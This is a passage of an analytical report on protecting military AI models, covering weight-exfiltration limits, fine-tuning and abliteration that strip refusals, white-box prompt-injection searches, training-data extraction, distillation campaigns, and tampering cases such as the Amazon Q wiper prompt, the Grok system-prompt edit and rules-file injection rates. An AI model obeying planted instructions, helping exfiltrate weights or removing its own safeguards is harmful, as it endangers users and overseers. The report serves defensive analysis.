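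The false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged, is less clear. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions puts it at 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. An honest answer of 500 tokens would raise five false alarms on average at 1%, but only about one such answer in twenty would raise any at 0.01%. The paper plots the rate in per cent, so the abstract may have left out the per cent sign. Anyone planning to use the method would still have to measure the rate on their own system.

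The limit also depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs honestly and does not itself leak the weights.
- The logs are complete and nobody has changed them.
- The thief can't predict which answers the server will check.
- Every outgoing message is a reply to an incoming one.
- The thief has no physical access and no side channel, such as the timing of the replies.

The random numbers need protection too. The paper's threat model allows outside users to choose seeds, but according to an appendix, the guarantees weaken sharply if an attacker can manipulate the randomness. The first assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because an intruder skilled enough to take over the model server might also reach the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving the verification server to a separate team or keeping it largely offline. That server also needs its own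 copy of the weights, which must be protected as well.

Checking a sample takes fairly little work. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling only detects theft. To prevent it, the defender would have to check every answer before releasing it, which would make users wait.

### A worked example with a one-terabyte model

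Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a 1 TB model on a system that sends out 1,000 GB a day. (They write "1000Gb", which strictly means gigabits, but their result requires gigabytes.) A thief who can use all of the traffic needs one day to move the model out. If verification limits the thief to 0.5% of the traffic, or 5 GB a day, it takes 200 days. The table adds 16-fold compression and an assumed 1% daily chance of detection. That part of the arithmetic is illustrative and comes from neither paper.

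| Situation | Data to move | Usable traffic per day | Days needed | Chance of finishing unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification, no compression | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1 | 0.99 |
| Verification, no compression | 1,000 GB | 5 GB | 200 | 0.13 |
| Verification and 16-fold compression | 62.5 GB | 5 GB | 12.5 | 0.88 |

Verification alone cuts the thief's chance of success from near certainty to about 0.13. Compressing the weights restores most of the lost chance, but may leave the thief with a weaker model. Rinberg and colleagues assume the weights can't be compressed, so their figure of 200 days applies only to a thief who wants an exact copy. To bring the chance of a compressed theft back down to 0.13, the defender would have to cut the usable traffic by another factor of 16 or raise the daily chance of detection from 1% to about 15%.

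The result also depends heavily on p, the daily probability of detection, which nobody has measured. At the 0.1% a day that Brown and colleagues assume, the thief would have a 0.82 probability of going undetected for all 200 days. Slowing a theft down is useful mainly when somebody is looking for it. That is a serious weakness against foreign intelligence services, since RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

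A very slow theft may not be worth finishing, because the model could be out of date by the end. This argument is weaker for a defence model trained on secret material, because some of that material could stay sensitive after the model is out of date.

### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time. It reduces E × N, the total traffic available to the thief, whereas verification reduces s. The example above already assumes a cap of 1,000 GB a day. Without a cap, a thief willing to risk an obvious transfer could send the weights as fast as the connection allowed, perhaps before anyone could react.

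Brown and colleagues call upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. The defender works out how much data legitimate users need and allows little more than that. Compressing the answers allows a lower limit. If the service also produces speech or images, the defender can put the software for these on separate machines and restrict the link between them and the servers that hold the language model. That link then needs to carry only text, even though users receive much larger files.

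Anthropic, formerly a supplier of models for Maven, has announced such limits for the environments that hold its own weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and described them as more experimental than the company's other new measures. Anthropic said the work had forced it to understand how data flowed out of its systems, which also helped it to detect and respond to attacks. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

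This was a plan and a progress report, and it gave no figure for the cap. Anthropic's later *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives the company's security goal as preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models.

The 2025 standard was also not meant to stop the attackers who matter most to a defence ministry: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. Outside partners that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent security controls. The listed examples include audit logs, code review and penetration testing, but not egress limits. A ministry that installs a commercial model on its own network should therefore not assume that the developer's egress cap applies there.

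### Forensic watermarks

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark in the weights that identifies a particular copy. It can help the owner prove that a copy is stolen and work out where it came from, but it doesn't prevent theft. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit message, enough to record a time and a server, in one layer of a model. Embedding takes about a tenth of a second on a data-centre graphics chip. They consider watermarking the most attractive of the defences they studied.

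The researchers could still read the whole watermark message after fine-tuning the marked model on 1.2 million tokens. They did not test whether somebody could remove the mark deliberately, and they do not report whether it survives their own compression method followed by the heavy retraining that a compressed model needs. Repairing Qwen2-1.5B after compression took a billion tokens, roughly 800 times as many as the watermark test used. It is therefore still unknown whether the mark would survive the kind of theft that the paper warns about.

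A defence programme could put a different mark in each delivered copy of the weights, so that it could tell whether a recovered file came from the integrator, a classified network or a field laptop. This would help in a case like the miqu leak, where a customer's employee put a copy online. It would do little against an intelligence service that keeps its copy private, because the owner can read the mark only by examining the weights themselves.

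### Routes around the limits, and quiet classified networks

Egress limits and inference verification control only the network connections they cover. Brown and colleagues explicitly exclude an insider with a USB drive from their model, and the formula doesn't account for a captured laptop or a spare copy on a less protected server. An engineer with permission to upload files to outside storage can send the weights through a channel that nobody checks for hidden data. Distillation also avoids the limits, because it needs only the model's answers.

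Encrypted backups are a less obvious route. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who copies an encrypted backup from a poorly guarded storage system then needs to steal only the key from the protected one. A key is typically about 32 bytes, which is too small for any practical egress limit to stop.

A classified network has much less traffic in which to hide stolen data. Suppose the logistics assistant has 500 users, each receiving ten pages of text a day. At Brown and colleagues' estimate of 240,000 bits per user, that is 15 megabytes a day. Even if every answer reached the thief and a tenth of each one carried hidden data, moving a 140-gigabyte model out would take about 256 years, or 16 years after 16-fold compression. The answers also stay inside the network, so the thief would need an accomplice there to collect them, and that person could probably carry the weights out on a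 drive instead. The defender could also check every answer, because there are so few. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of a defence system, but they suggest that smuggling weights out through a chatbot's answers is mainly a danger for services with many users.

A programme built on an open-weight model may have much less to steal. If its fine-tuned weights are an add-on a hundredth of the size of the full model, the thief needs only 1.4 gigabytes. Moving that out would take about two and a half years instead of 256, even without compression. On a busier network, it could take only days.

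Defence programmes also move weights on purpose, for deliveries, backups and updates. Each transfer needs an exception to the egress limit large enough for an entire model, and an attacker who can use that exception no longer has to hide the weights in the model's answers.

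## What an adversary gains from a stolen or copied model

Anyone with a full copy of a model's weights can run the model in private, train it to stop refusing requests, search for inputs that make it fail, and try to recover text it memorised in training. The evidence for all of this comes from open-weight models, which give anyone who downloads them the same technical access a thief would have. Nobody appears to have publicly described what a state did with a stolen military model, so applying these results to defence programmes is an inference.

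### Running the model at the adversary's own cost

An adversary that steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it marks the figure as speculative. The adversary pays only for the chips and electricity to run the model. A 140-gigabyte model just fits on two data-centre graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen of these chips, and more if many people use it at once. A state can afford that, although American export controls make such chips harder for China to get.

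The developer also cannot monitor how an adversary uses a private copy, or cut off access to it. Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company could do this because Claude runs on systems it oversees.

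Chinese military researchers have shown that they want models they can run privately. According to a Reuters review of their papers, carried by MyJoyOnline, researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Stolen weights would have met the same need, and the unit would not have had to train a substitute.

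The thief gets only the model. Someone who stole the logistics assistant's weights would not have its library of stock levels and unit locations, or the tools that look up parts. The copy could draft a plausible transport request, but it couldn't provide the current location of the brigade's spare tyres. It would also receive no updates.

### Removing its refusals by further training

Developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as help with making a weapon. That behaviour is stored in the weights, so whoever holds the weights can train it away. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did so for less than $200 on a single graphics chip, as they report in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. The largest model they modified, with 70 billion parameters, then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests and lost little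 of its general ability.

A newer technique, abliteration, finds the internal pattern associated with refusals and removes it. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that search term. Many are probably variants of one another, and a listing isn't evidence that a model still works well, but the number suggests that the technique doesn't require rare skill.

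Users can sometimes get past a model's refusals without touching the weights. Mindgard took a week to get past those of Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6 by interfering with the instructions that govern its answers. The model then produced material on bombs and nerve agents. A provider that sees such a conversation can block the user or repair the weakness. Someone who has removed the refusals by changing the weights of a private copy doesn't face either risk and doesn't need to work around the refusals again.

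An adversary can also adapt a copy to its own purposes through further training. Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that PLA-linked researchers fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues to create ChatBIT, which was intended for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had few ways to enforce them once the weights were public. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that so little data could have achieved much.

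Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge. It exposes little dangerous knowledge in a spare-parts assistant and more in a frontier model that is good at finding software flaws. The change affects only the copy, and permissions on the brigade's own network still control which tool calls go through.

### Searching offline for inputs that make it fail

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's internal numbers to find an input that produces a chosen wrong output. Let x be the ordinary text in front of the model, δ the text that the attacker can add to it, and y* the output he wants. He looks for the δ that makes

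p(y* | x + δ, θ)

as large as possible. Since he has the weights θ, he can calculate this probability exactly. He can also calculate its gradient, which indicates how the probability would respond to changes in each part of δ. An ordinary user sees only the answers and has to work by trial and error, and thousands of failed attempts may attract attention. The thief can fail as often as he likes on his own machine.

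Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in *May I have your Attention?* against StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against prompt injection that train a model to keep its instructions separate from the data it reads. The protected models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The attack guided its search with the models' attention, the internal values that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the rest. It succeeded in up to 70% of cases while only modestly increasing the amount of text the attacker had to add.

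An adversary could search for wording that makes the logistics assistant ignore a shortage when placed in a supplier's parts bulletin. But x also includes the system prompt and any other documents the search step retrieves. A thief who has only the weights must guess these, and wording that works with a wrong guess may fail on the real system. The 70% is also the best result on small models, so it is not an estimate for a large model in a fielded system. Programmes can run the same search on their own models before an adversary does.

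Some attacks don't require stolen weights. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reports that a Chinese group hid written commands inside images of tanks and warships, and that GPT-4o and two versions of Claude read and obeyed them. Stolen weights save an attacker the most effort when a system's defences already stop simple attacks like this one.

### Recovering memorised training data

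Models can memorise passages from their training data, and someone with the weights can measure how well. If z is a passage of 50 tokens and c is the text that comes before it, the probability that the model reproduces it word for word is

p(z | c, θ) = p(z₁ | c, θ) × p(z₂ | c, z₁, θ) × … × p(z₅₀ | c, z₁, …, z₄₉, θ).

The product of the token probabilities is tiny for text that the model has not memorised. For the product to reach even 50%, the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6%.

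Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 17 models and 50 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a passage. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books.

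The result applies only partly to the logistics assistant. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, whereas a requisition may appear in a single file. But fine-tuning often goes through a small dataset several times, and military forms repeat the same phrases. Cooper and colleagues also knew the text they were looking for, while an intelligence service would have to prompt the model with a likely opening, such as the standard heading of a form, and examine the output. A passage with a probability of 0.1% would appear about once in a thousand attempts, which takes little computing, but the thief would still have to tell it apart from text the model had made up.

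If the programme built its model on public weights, comparing the two versions helps. For any passage z, the thief calculates

log p(z | θ fine-tuned) − log p(z | θ base).

A large value means that fine-tuning made the passage much more likely, which is a hint, but not proof, that the passage or something similar was in the secret dataset. A model fine-tuned on hundreds of requisitions will also assign a higher probability to an invented one.

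In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning data could be recovered from a model. In their experiment, the maker of an open-weight model trains it before release to reproduce later fine-tuning data on command. A customer then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private examples. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They recovered word for word up to 76.3% of the queries in a set of 5,000 examples under realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% under more favourable ones. They needed only the fine-tuned model's answers, not its weights.

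These rates apply to a sabotaged base model, so they overstate what an adversary could recover after an ordinary theft. They do show that a model can retain thousands of fine-tuning examples in recoverable form. The problem is hard to avoid in intelligence work because, as NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot* points out, a model needs access to a government's intelligence data before it can offer much insight. Public experiments don't appear to have used classified data, so nobody outside government knows how much data an adversary could recover from a military model.

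### Why the loss is permanent

The owner of a model can't disable a stolen copy of its weights the way they could disable a stolen password by changing it, because the copy doesn't need to contact the owner to work.

Training a new model after a theft repairs only part of the damage. It can make the thief's attack inputs unreliable, because the thief developed them on the old weights, but some may still work if both models share the same base weights. The stolen copy still answers questions as before and still contains any requisitions it memorised.

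Replacing the model is also slow. The programme has to train new weights, test them on the real tasks, adjust the prompts, get security approval and deliver the new model to every network and laptop. The Pentagon missed its own deadline for removing Claude, even though the replacement models already existed. A programme that had to fine-tune a new model first could take longer.

How long an adversary benefits from a stolen model depends on what they wanted from it. A general-purpose model loses value as better ones appear. Attack inputs are useful until the programme changes its model, which could take years on a disconnected laptop. A deployment date may be worthless after a week, but knowledge of a vehicle's weakness can be useful for as long as the vehicle is in service.

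### Theft compared with distillation

Distillation is a cheaper way to get some of these benefits. The copier sends a model (the teacher) many questions x, collects its answers y and trains another model (the student) on the pairs. If φ stands for the student's weights, training looks for the φ that minimises

−Σ log p(y | x, φ),

so that the teacher's answers become likely answers from the student. Nothing in this calculation pushes φ towards the teacher's own weights θ. The student may be a tenth of the size and have a different architecture. Distillation therefore does not yield the original weights, however many answers the copier collects.

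Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, treats "model extraction" as another name for distillation, whereas RAND uses it to mean inferring the weights themselves.

| | Stolen weights | Distilled copy | Comparable open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A machine that holds the file | A large number of answers | None |
| General ability | Everything the original can do | Selected abilities, usually weaker | Somewhat behind the best closed models |
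| Refusals | Present until the thief removes them | May not carry over | Present until the user removes them |
| White-box attack | On the exact model | On a stand-in, so results may not transfer | On a stand-in, unless the target uses the same base |
| Private training data | Whatever the model memorised | Only what appeared in the collected answers | None from the target's fine-tuning |

A thief can also distil the stolen model better than a customer could, because someone with the weights can see the probability of every possible token at each step, while a customer usually sees only the token that the software picked.

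Distillation is much less practical against a closed military network than against a public chatbot. A billion tokens of English text take up roughly four gigabytes. At the 15 megabytes a day assumed earlier for the classified logistics assistant, an accomplice who copied every answer would need about nine months to collect that much, and most of the text would be about spare parts. Distillation mainly threatens the commercial models that defence programmes build on.

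### The advisory of September 2026

American officials say Chinese companies already distil American models on a large scale. In April 2026 the White House complained of "industrial-scale" campaigns. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios said the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. On 8 September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, followed with an advisory issued jointly with the FBI and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.

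The agencies named six companies, which they said had taken billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* give the allegations against each.

| Company | Alleged period | Alleged targets and purpose |
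|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, to help train its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025 | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, for the coding and mathematics of its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude and GPT-5, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Not given | Reasoning and training data; also attempted prompt injection against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
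| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Reasoning and coding abilities |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also criticized DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the cost of the data it allegedly obtained by distillation.

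Much of the advisory is about how the companies allegedly disguised their requests. They allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market proxy services that pass requests on to American models. These hide where a request came from and get round the ban on customers in China buying access. Other software spread requests over pools of premium accounts and switched to another route when a provider blocked one. Because providers often hide a model's step-by-step reasoning, some prompts asked the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

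The agencies advise providers to look for accounts that run around the clock without human pauses, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. They also recommend stricter identity checks and want model developers, cloud hosts and resellers to share what they find, since each may see only part of a campaign. ExecutiveGov lists detection, altered responses and information sharing as the three immediate steps. Providers can also add controlled noise to answers (differential privacy), but this makes the answers less accurate for everyone.

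The most contentious recommendation is to alter responses without telling the customer. A provider might shorten the reasoning, vary the style or switch a suspect to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that every false alarm leaves an honest customer with worse answers and no way to know. Defence contractors have particular reason to worry, because an integrator that tests an assistant day and night through a cloud reseller would show several of the warning signs. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but the published accounts mention no such notice for ordinary customers.

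China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless on 9 September, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Moonshot had earlier denied building Kimi K3 by distillation.

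The Commerce Ministry's statement defends the practice more than it denies in detail that the six companies engaged in it. The American case is hard for outsiders to check, because it presumably depends on customer records and intelligence. The agencies said only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing directed them.

### Do distilled American models reach the Chinese military?

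In a study that the Jamestown Foundation in Washington published on 30 July 2026, Cheung reviewed dozens of open Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that Chinese institutions are using, or proposing to use, distilled models for surveillance, military and cyber operations. Reuters checked the literature and added about two dozen cases of its own, for a total of more than 80 papers and patents.

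Some of the evidence is solid. The Unit 96941 paper on code summaries names both the American teacher model and the military user. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police and trained a model on answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, correcting the weaker ones by hand. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that classifies social media posts.

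None of these teachers was a leading model by 2026. Cheung explains that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so the papers show the least that China can do now. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what China has done since. The tasks, summarising code and sorting text, are also much simpler than planning an operation.

The more military examples provide less evidence about American models. The review in MyJoyOnline includes a PLA university that shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, and an academy that put target recognition on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations, but it does not identify the teacher model in either case as American. Cheung writes that most of the public security research appears to distil Chinese models, though many of these were themselves built partly by distilling Western ones.

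That last claim depends partly on a study in which researchers got Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to say that OpenAI had created it. This is some evidence for the claim, but the internet contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and a model trained on it can pick up such phrases without anyone having deliberately distilled the chatbot.

Some of Cheung's references also do not match his claims. He cites one paper as an attempt to hide that a model had been distilled, but its title describes a backdoor attack in federated learning, where several parties train a model together, and he writes in his own note that the method uses distillation to make a tampered model harder to detect. Three other references appear to have been swapped. The paper cited for the hidden commands in images of tanks has a title about watermarks, the one cited for removing watermarks has a title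 about classifying text, and the one cited for the social media classifier has a title about prompt injection in military command systems. Each claim has a matching title elsewhere in the notes, so this looks like an editing error rather than invention.

The study is therefore good evidence that researchers tied to the Chinese military have trained models on American outputs, but weak evidence that distilled American frontier models run in Chinese weapons or command systems. Cheung calls the role of distillation in China's AI industry problematic but "not decisive".

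### Whether theft matters less than claimed

The argument for worrying less about theft is that an adversary can soon download an equally good model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

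If an equally good open model appears L months after a closed one, a thief who steals the closed model at age a has

L − a

months of exclusive use left. With L at four months, stealing a month-old model gains him three months, and stealing a six-month-old one gains him nothing that he couldn't soon have had for free. Military systems often run models that have been on the market for a while, so many thefts from them would fall into the second group. An unreleased model is worth more, since a is then negative.

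Estimates of L vary. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into seven or eight. It also warns that outside companies may run the open models badly during private tests, making the gap look larger than it is. Hacking ability matters more to an armed force than an average of many tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of six to seven months, from October 2026. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

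A lead of a few months can matter when progress is uneven. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in AI models' hacking ability, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A state that stole either model then would have had months to search for software flaws with a tool that other attackers lacked.

China also has strong models of its own. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that a dozen PLA procurement notices from 2025 pointed to the use of DeepSeek. These models are cheap, and their users already understand them and don't suspect that an American agency planted something in them. For general office work, a Chinese ministry would have little reason to prefer a stolen American model.

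This reasoning does not apply well to a model fine-tuned on classified data. Epoch's index measures general abilities such as reasoning and coding. An open-weight model may overtake the logistics assistant at both within months, but no public model will learn the brigade's requisitions, because they are not on the internet. There is therefore no L after which everyone has this kind of information.

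Not every fine-tuned model is valuable to an adversary. One who steals an assistant built to fill in American transport forms wants the information behind it, not its skill with the forms. How much of that information he can recover depends on how the integrator built the system. The stolen weights won't contain deployment dates that were only in the retrieved documents. But if the integrator trained the model on those dates, a small, outdated model on a captured laptop may be worth more to the adversary than the newest commercial model.

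## How prompts and configuration are altered before they reach the model

An adversary who steals a copy of a model can study it in private, but has to reach the text and settings around the weights to change what the real system does. This is often easier than reaching the weights, because many more people can edit the text and settings and because a harmful edit can look like ordinary writing. The cases below all come from commercial products, mostly coding assistants (AI tools that write and run programs), so any lessons for defence programmes are inferences.

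### How the software assembles the text

Suppose a logistician asks the logistics assistant which of three units should get the next delivery of tyres. With rules files included, the string x that reaches the model is

x = s + r + t + d + u.

Here s stands for the system prompt, r for any rules files, t for the tool descriptions, d for the retrieved documents and u for the logistician's question. Rules files are standing instructions saved in a project's folder, and coding assistants load them automatically. The order of the parts varies between products. An attacker can also tamper with the chat template that joins the parts, which is stored in the model file.

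| Part | Who can change it | When the change gets in |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The integrator's developers, administrators of the control plane, and anyone who takes over their accounts or build system | When the integrator builds or updates the product; on a hosted service, at any moment |
| Rules files | Anyone who can write to the project's folder, or to the public project it came from | When a developer copies or opens the project |
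| Tool descriptions | Whoever makes the tool; for a tool on an outside server, whoever runs the server | When the tool connects, and again whenever the server sends a new description |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone who may file a document, suppliers included | At any time before the question |
| User input | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes in | When the user asks |

A change to the system prompt affects every conversation until somebody reverses it, whereas an altered document affects only the questions for which the search step retrieves it.

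Rules files are a risk even if the logistics assistant has none of its own. The integrator's programmers may well use coding assistants to build it, and a coding assistant can edit the file that holds the system prompt. An attacker who plants a rule in a programmer's project could therefore get the coding assistant to change the military prompt.

Attackers keep finding new places to hide instructions. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the coding tool Windsurf that let an attacker put instructions in a file name. The paper also cites a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 "skills", which are shared instruction files that prepare an assistant for a particular task. Snyk found critical problems in 13.4% of them. Publishing a skill takes a text file and a week-old account on GitHub, the main public host of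 software projects.

### Why the model can't reliably tell which text carries authority

Unlike an ordinary computer system, which checks who is asking to open a file, a language model does not check who wrote its instructions. It processes its whole input as one string, and nothing in the calculation records who wrote which part. Liu and colleagues call this an architectural problem, because trusted instructions and untrusted content enter as a single stream with no structural boundary between them.

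Developers try to create a boundary by training models to give more weight to text between the operator's markers. This helps, but training only makes that behaviour more likely and does not guarantee it. The attack by Pandya and colleagues described earlier could get past two defences of this type.

Better separation would also not protect against a tampered system prompt. If somebody changes the prompt at the integrator, the altered line still arrives between the correct markers, in the position the model is trained to favour. Training a model to follow its operator more reliably would also make it more likely to follow the altered line.

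Permissions in the surrounding software limit the damage a tampered prompt can do, as long as the model can't change them. A flaw in GitHub Copilot let hidden text in a project's source files make the assistant edit a settings file. The assistant could then run commands without the user's approval.

### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers can install as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. Amazon publishes the extension's source code in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. Anyone can propose a change by submitting a pull request, which Amazon's staff can accept or reject.

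The attack on Amazon Q began with a pull request from outside. HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon's AI Assistant*, which relays 404 Media's reporting, says a random account without access rights submitted it in late June 2025. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) dates the pull request to 13 July, the day HackMag says the attacker added the malicious code.

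Amazon's build service, CodeBuild, automatically compiled and tested proposed changes, using an access token for the repository that it held in memory. AWS (2025) confirmed in a bulletin on CodeBuild that code inside a pull request could read this memory and extract the token, and that an attacker had done so. The token gave write as well as read access to the repository. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), AWS's bulletin for CVE-2025-8217, describes the token as "inappropriately scoped".

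According to AWS, the build service ran the code in the attacker's pull request before anyone decided whether to accept it, although some commentary at the time suggested that Amazon had accepted the request.

The attacker used the token to add code to the repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0, published on 17 July. The code contained a prompt instructing the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told The Stack that the attacker had put the prompt and the code that downloaded it in separate changes. The attacker also waited for a Sunday and used an automation account whose activity would look routine.

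According to SC Media, AWS responded to a report from security researchers. It revoked the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew 1.84.0. It published the bulletin on 23 July, the day 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* broke the story. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist, estimated that version 1.84.0 had been the default for about two days. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but the published accounts don't give a number for that version.

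AWS says that it distributed the malicious code but that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in any service or customer environment. According to the more exact catalogue entry, carried by INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the planted code did run when the extension started, but the error made its call to the assistant fail. The prompt therefore appears never to have reached a model. The attacker told 404 Media that the error was deliberate, while the security company Wiz attributes it to a typo.

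Quinn objected that AWS couldn't know that nothing had happened, because the prompt asked for a log of the deletions on the user's own machine, where AWS couldn't see it. This objection is fairly weak for the prompt the attacker is known to have planted, because AWS based its conclusion on the code, and if the call could not succeed, there were no deletions to log. Bargury's question about what else the attacker did with the token is harder to answer. Outsiders could not check, because AWS had not published the pull requests that extracted the token.

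Closing this route also left a similar one open. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes how its researchers took over another AWS repository in August 2025. The repository restricted whose pull requests could start a build, but a mistake in the filter let through an account the researchers had registered. Amazon's new memory protection did not cover the process that held the token. The repository contained a software kit that Wiz found in 66% of cloud environments. AWS fixed the filter within two days, and AWS (2026) says its logs show nobody else had used the mistake.

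### Grok's system prompt, May 2025

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the behaviour of xAI's Grok without malicious software, by editing the system prompt of the version that answers posts on the social network X. The chatbot then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement carried by VentureBeat, xAI said an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

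xAI normally had other staff review changes to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the process "was circumvented in this incident". It promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub.

Neowin notes that xAI did not say who made the change. The promised checks on employees suggest that it came through an account with permission to edit the prompt, though an outsider could have taken over such an account. It was the second such episode in a few months. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when the chatbot briefly censored certain sources.

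The Amazon Q attacker started without any access and gained it through the supplier's build process. Whoever changed Grok's prompt apparently already had access and only had to avoid the review, so securing a build server would not have prevented the change. The Grok edit also took effect immediately, because a hosted service uses a new prompt as soon as it is saved, whereas the Amazon Q prompt could not take effect until it was released and users installed it.

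People noticed the Grok change quickly because the answers were bizarre and public. Grok has since been added to GenAI.mil, where its answers are not public. Published accounts don't describe how xAI or the Pentagon controls changes to that version's prompt, which may differ from the one used on X.

### How often planted instructions work

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that instructions planted in rules files succeeded in 41% to 84% of tests on two coding assistants, Cursor (version 1.2.2) and GitHub Copilot (version 1.102).

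The researchers took five popular rules files from a public collection and matched each with a real software project of 1,400 to 10,000 lines. They wrote 314 malicious instructions, based on a library of test attacks that security teams use to check their defences, and removed giveaway words such as "steal". In each test they put one instruction into the rules file, asked the assistant to refactor the project (tidy up its code) according to the rules, and recorded the commands it ran for the next three minutes. Both assistants could run commands without asking for approval.

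When Cursor chose the model automatically, 66.9% to 84.1% of the instructions succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers tried the other combinations on a single project, written in TypeScript.

| Coding assistant | Model | Success rate on the TypeScript project |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% in another table of the paper) |
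| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
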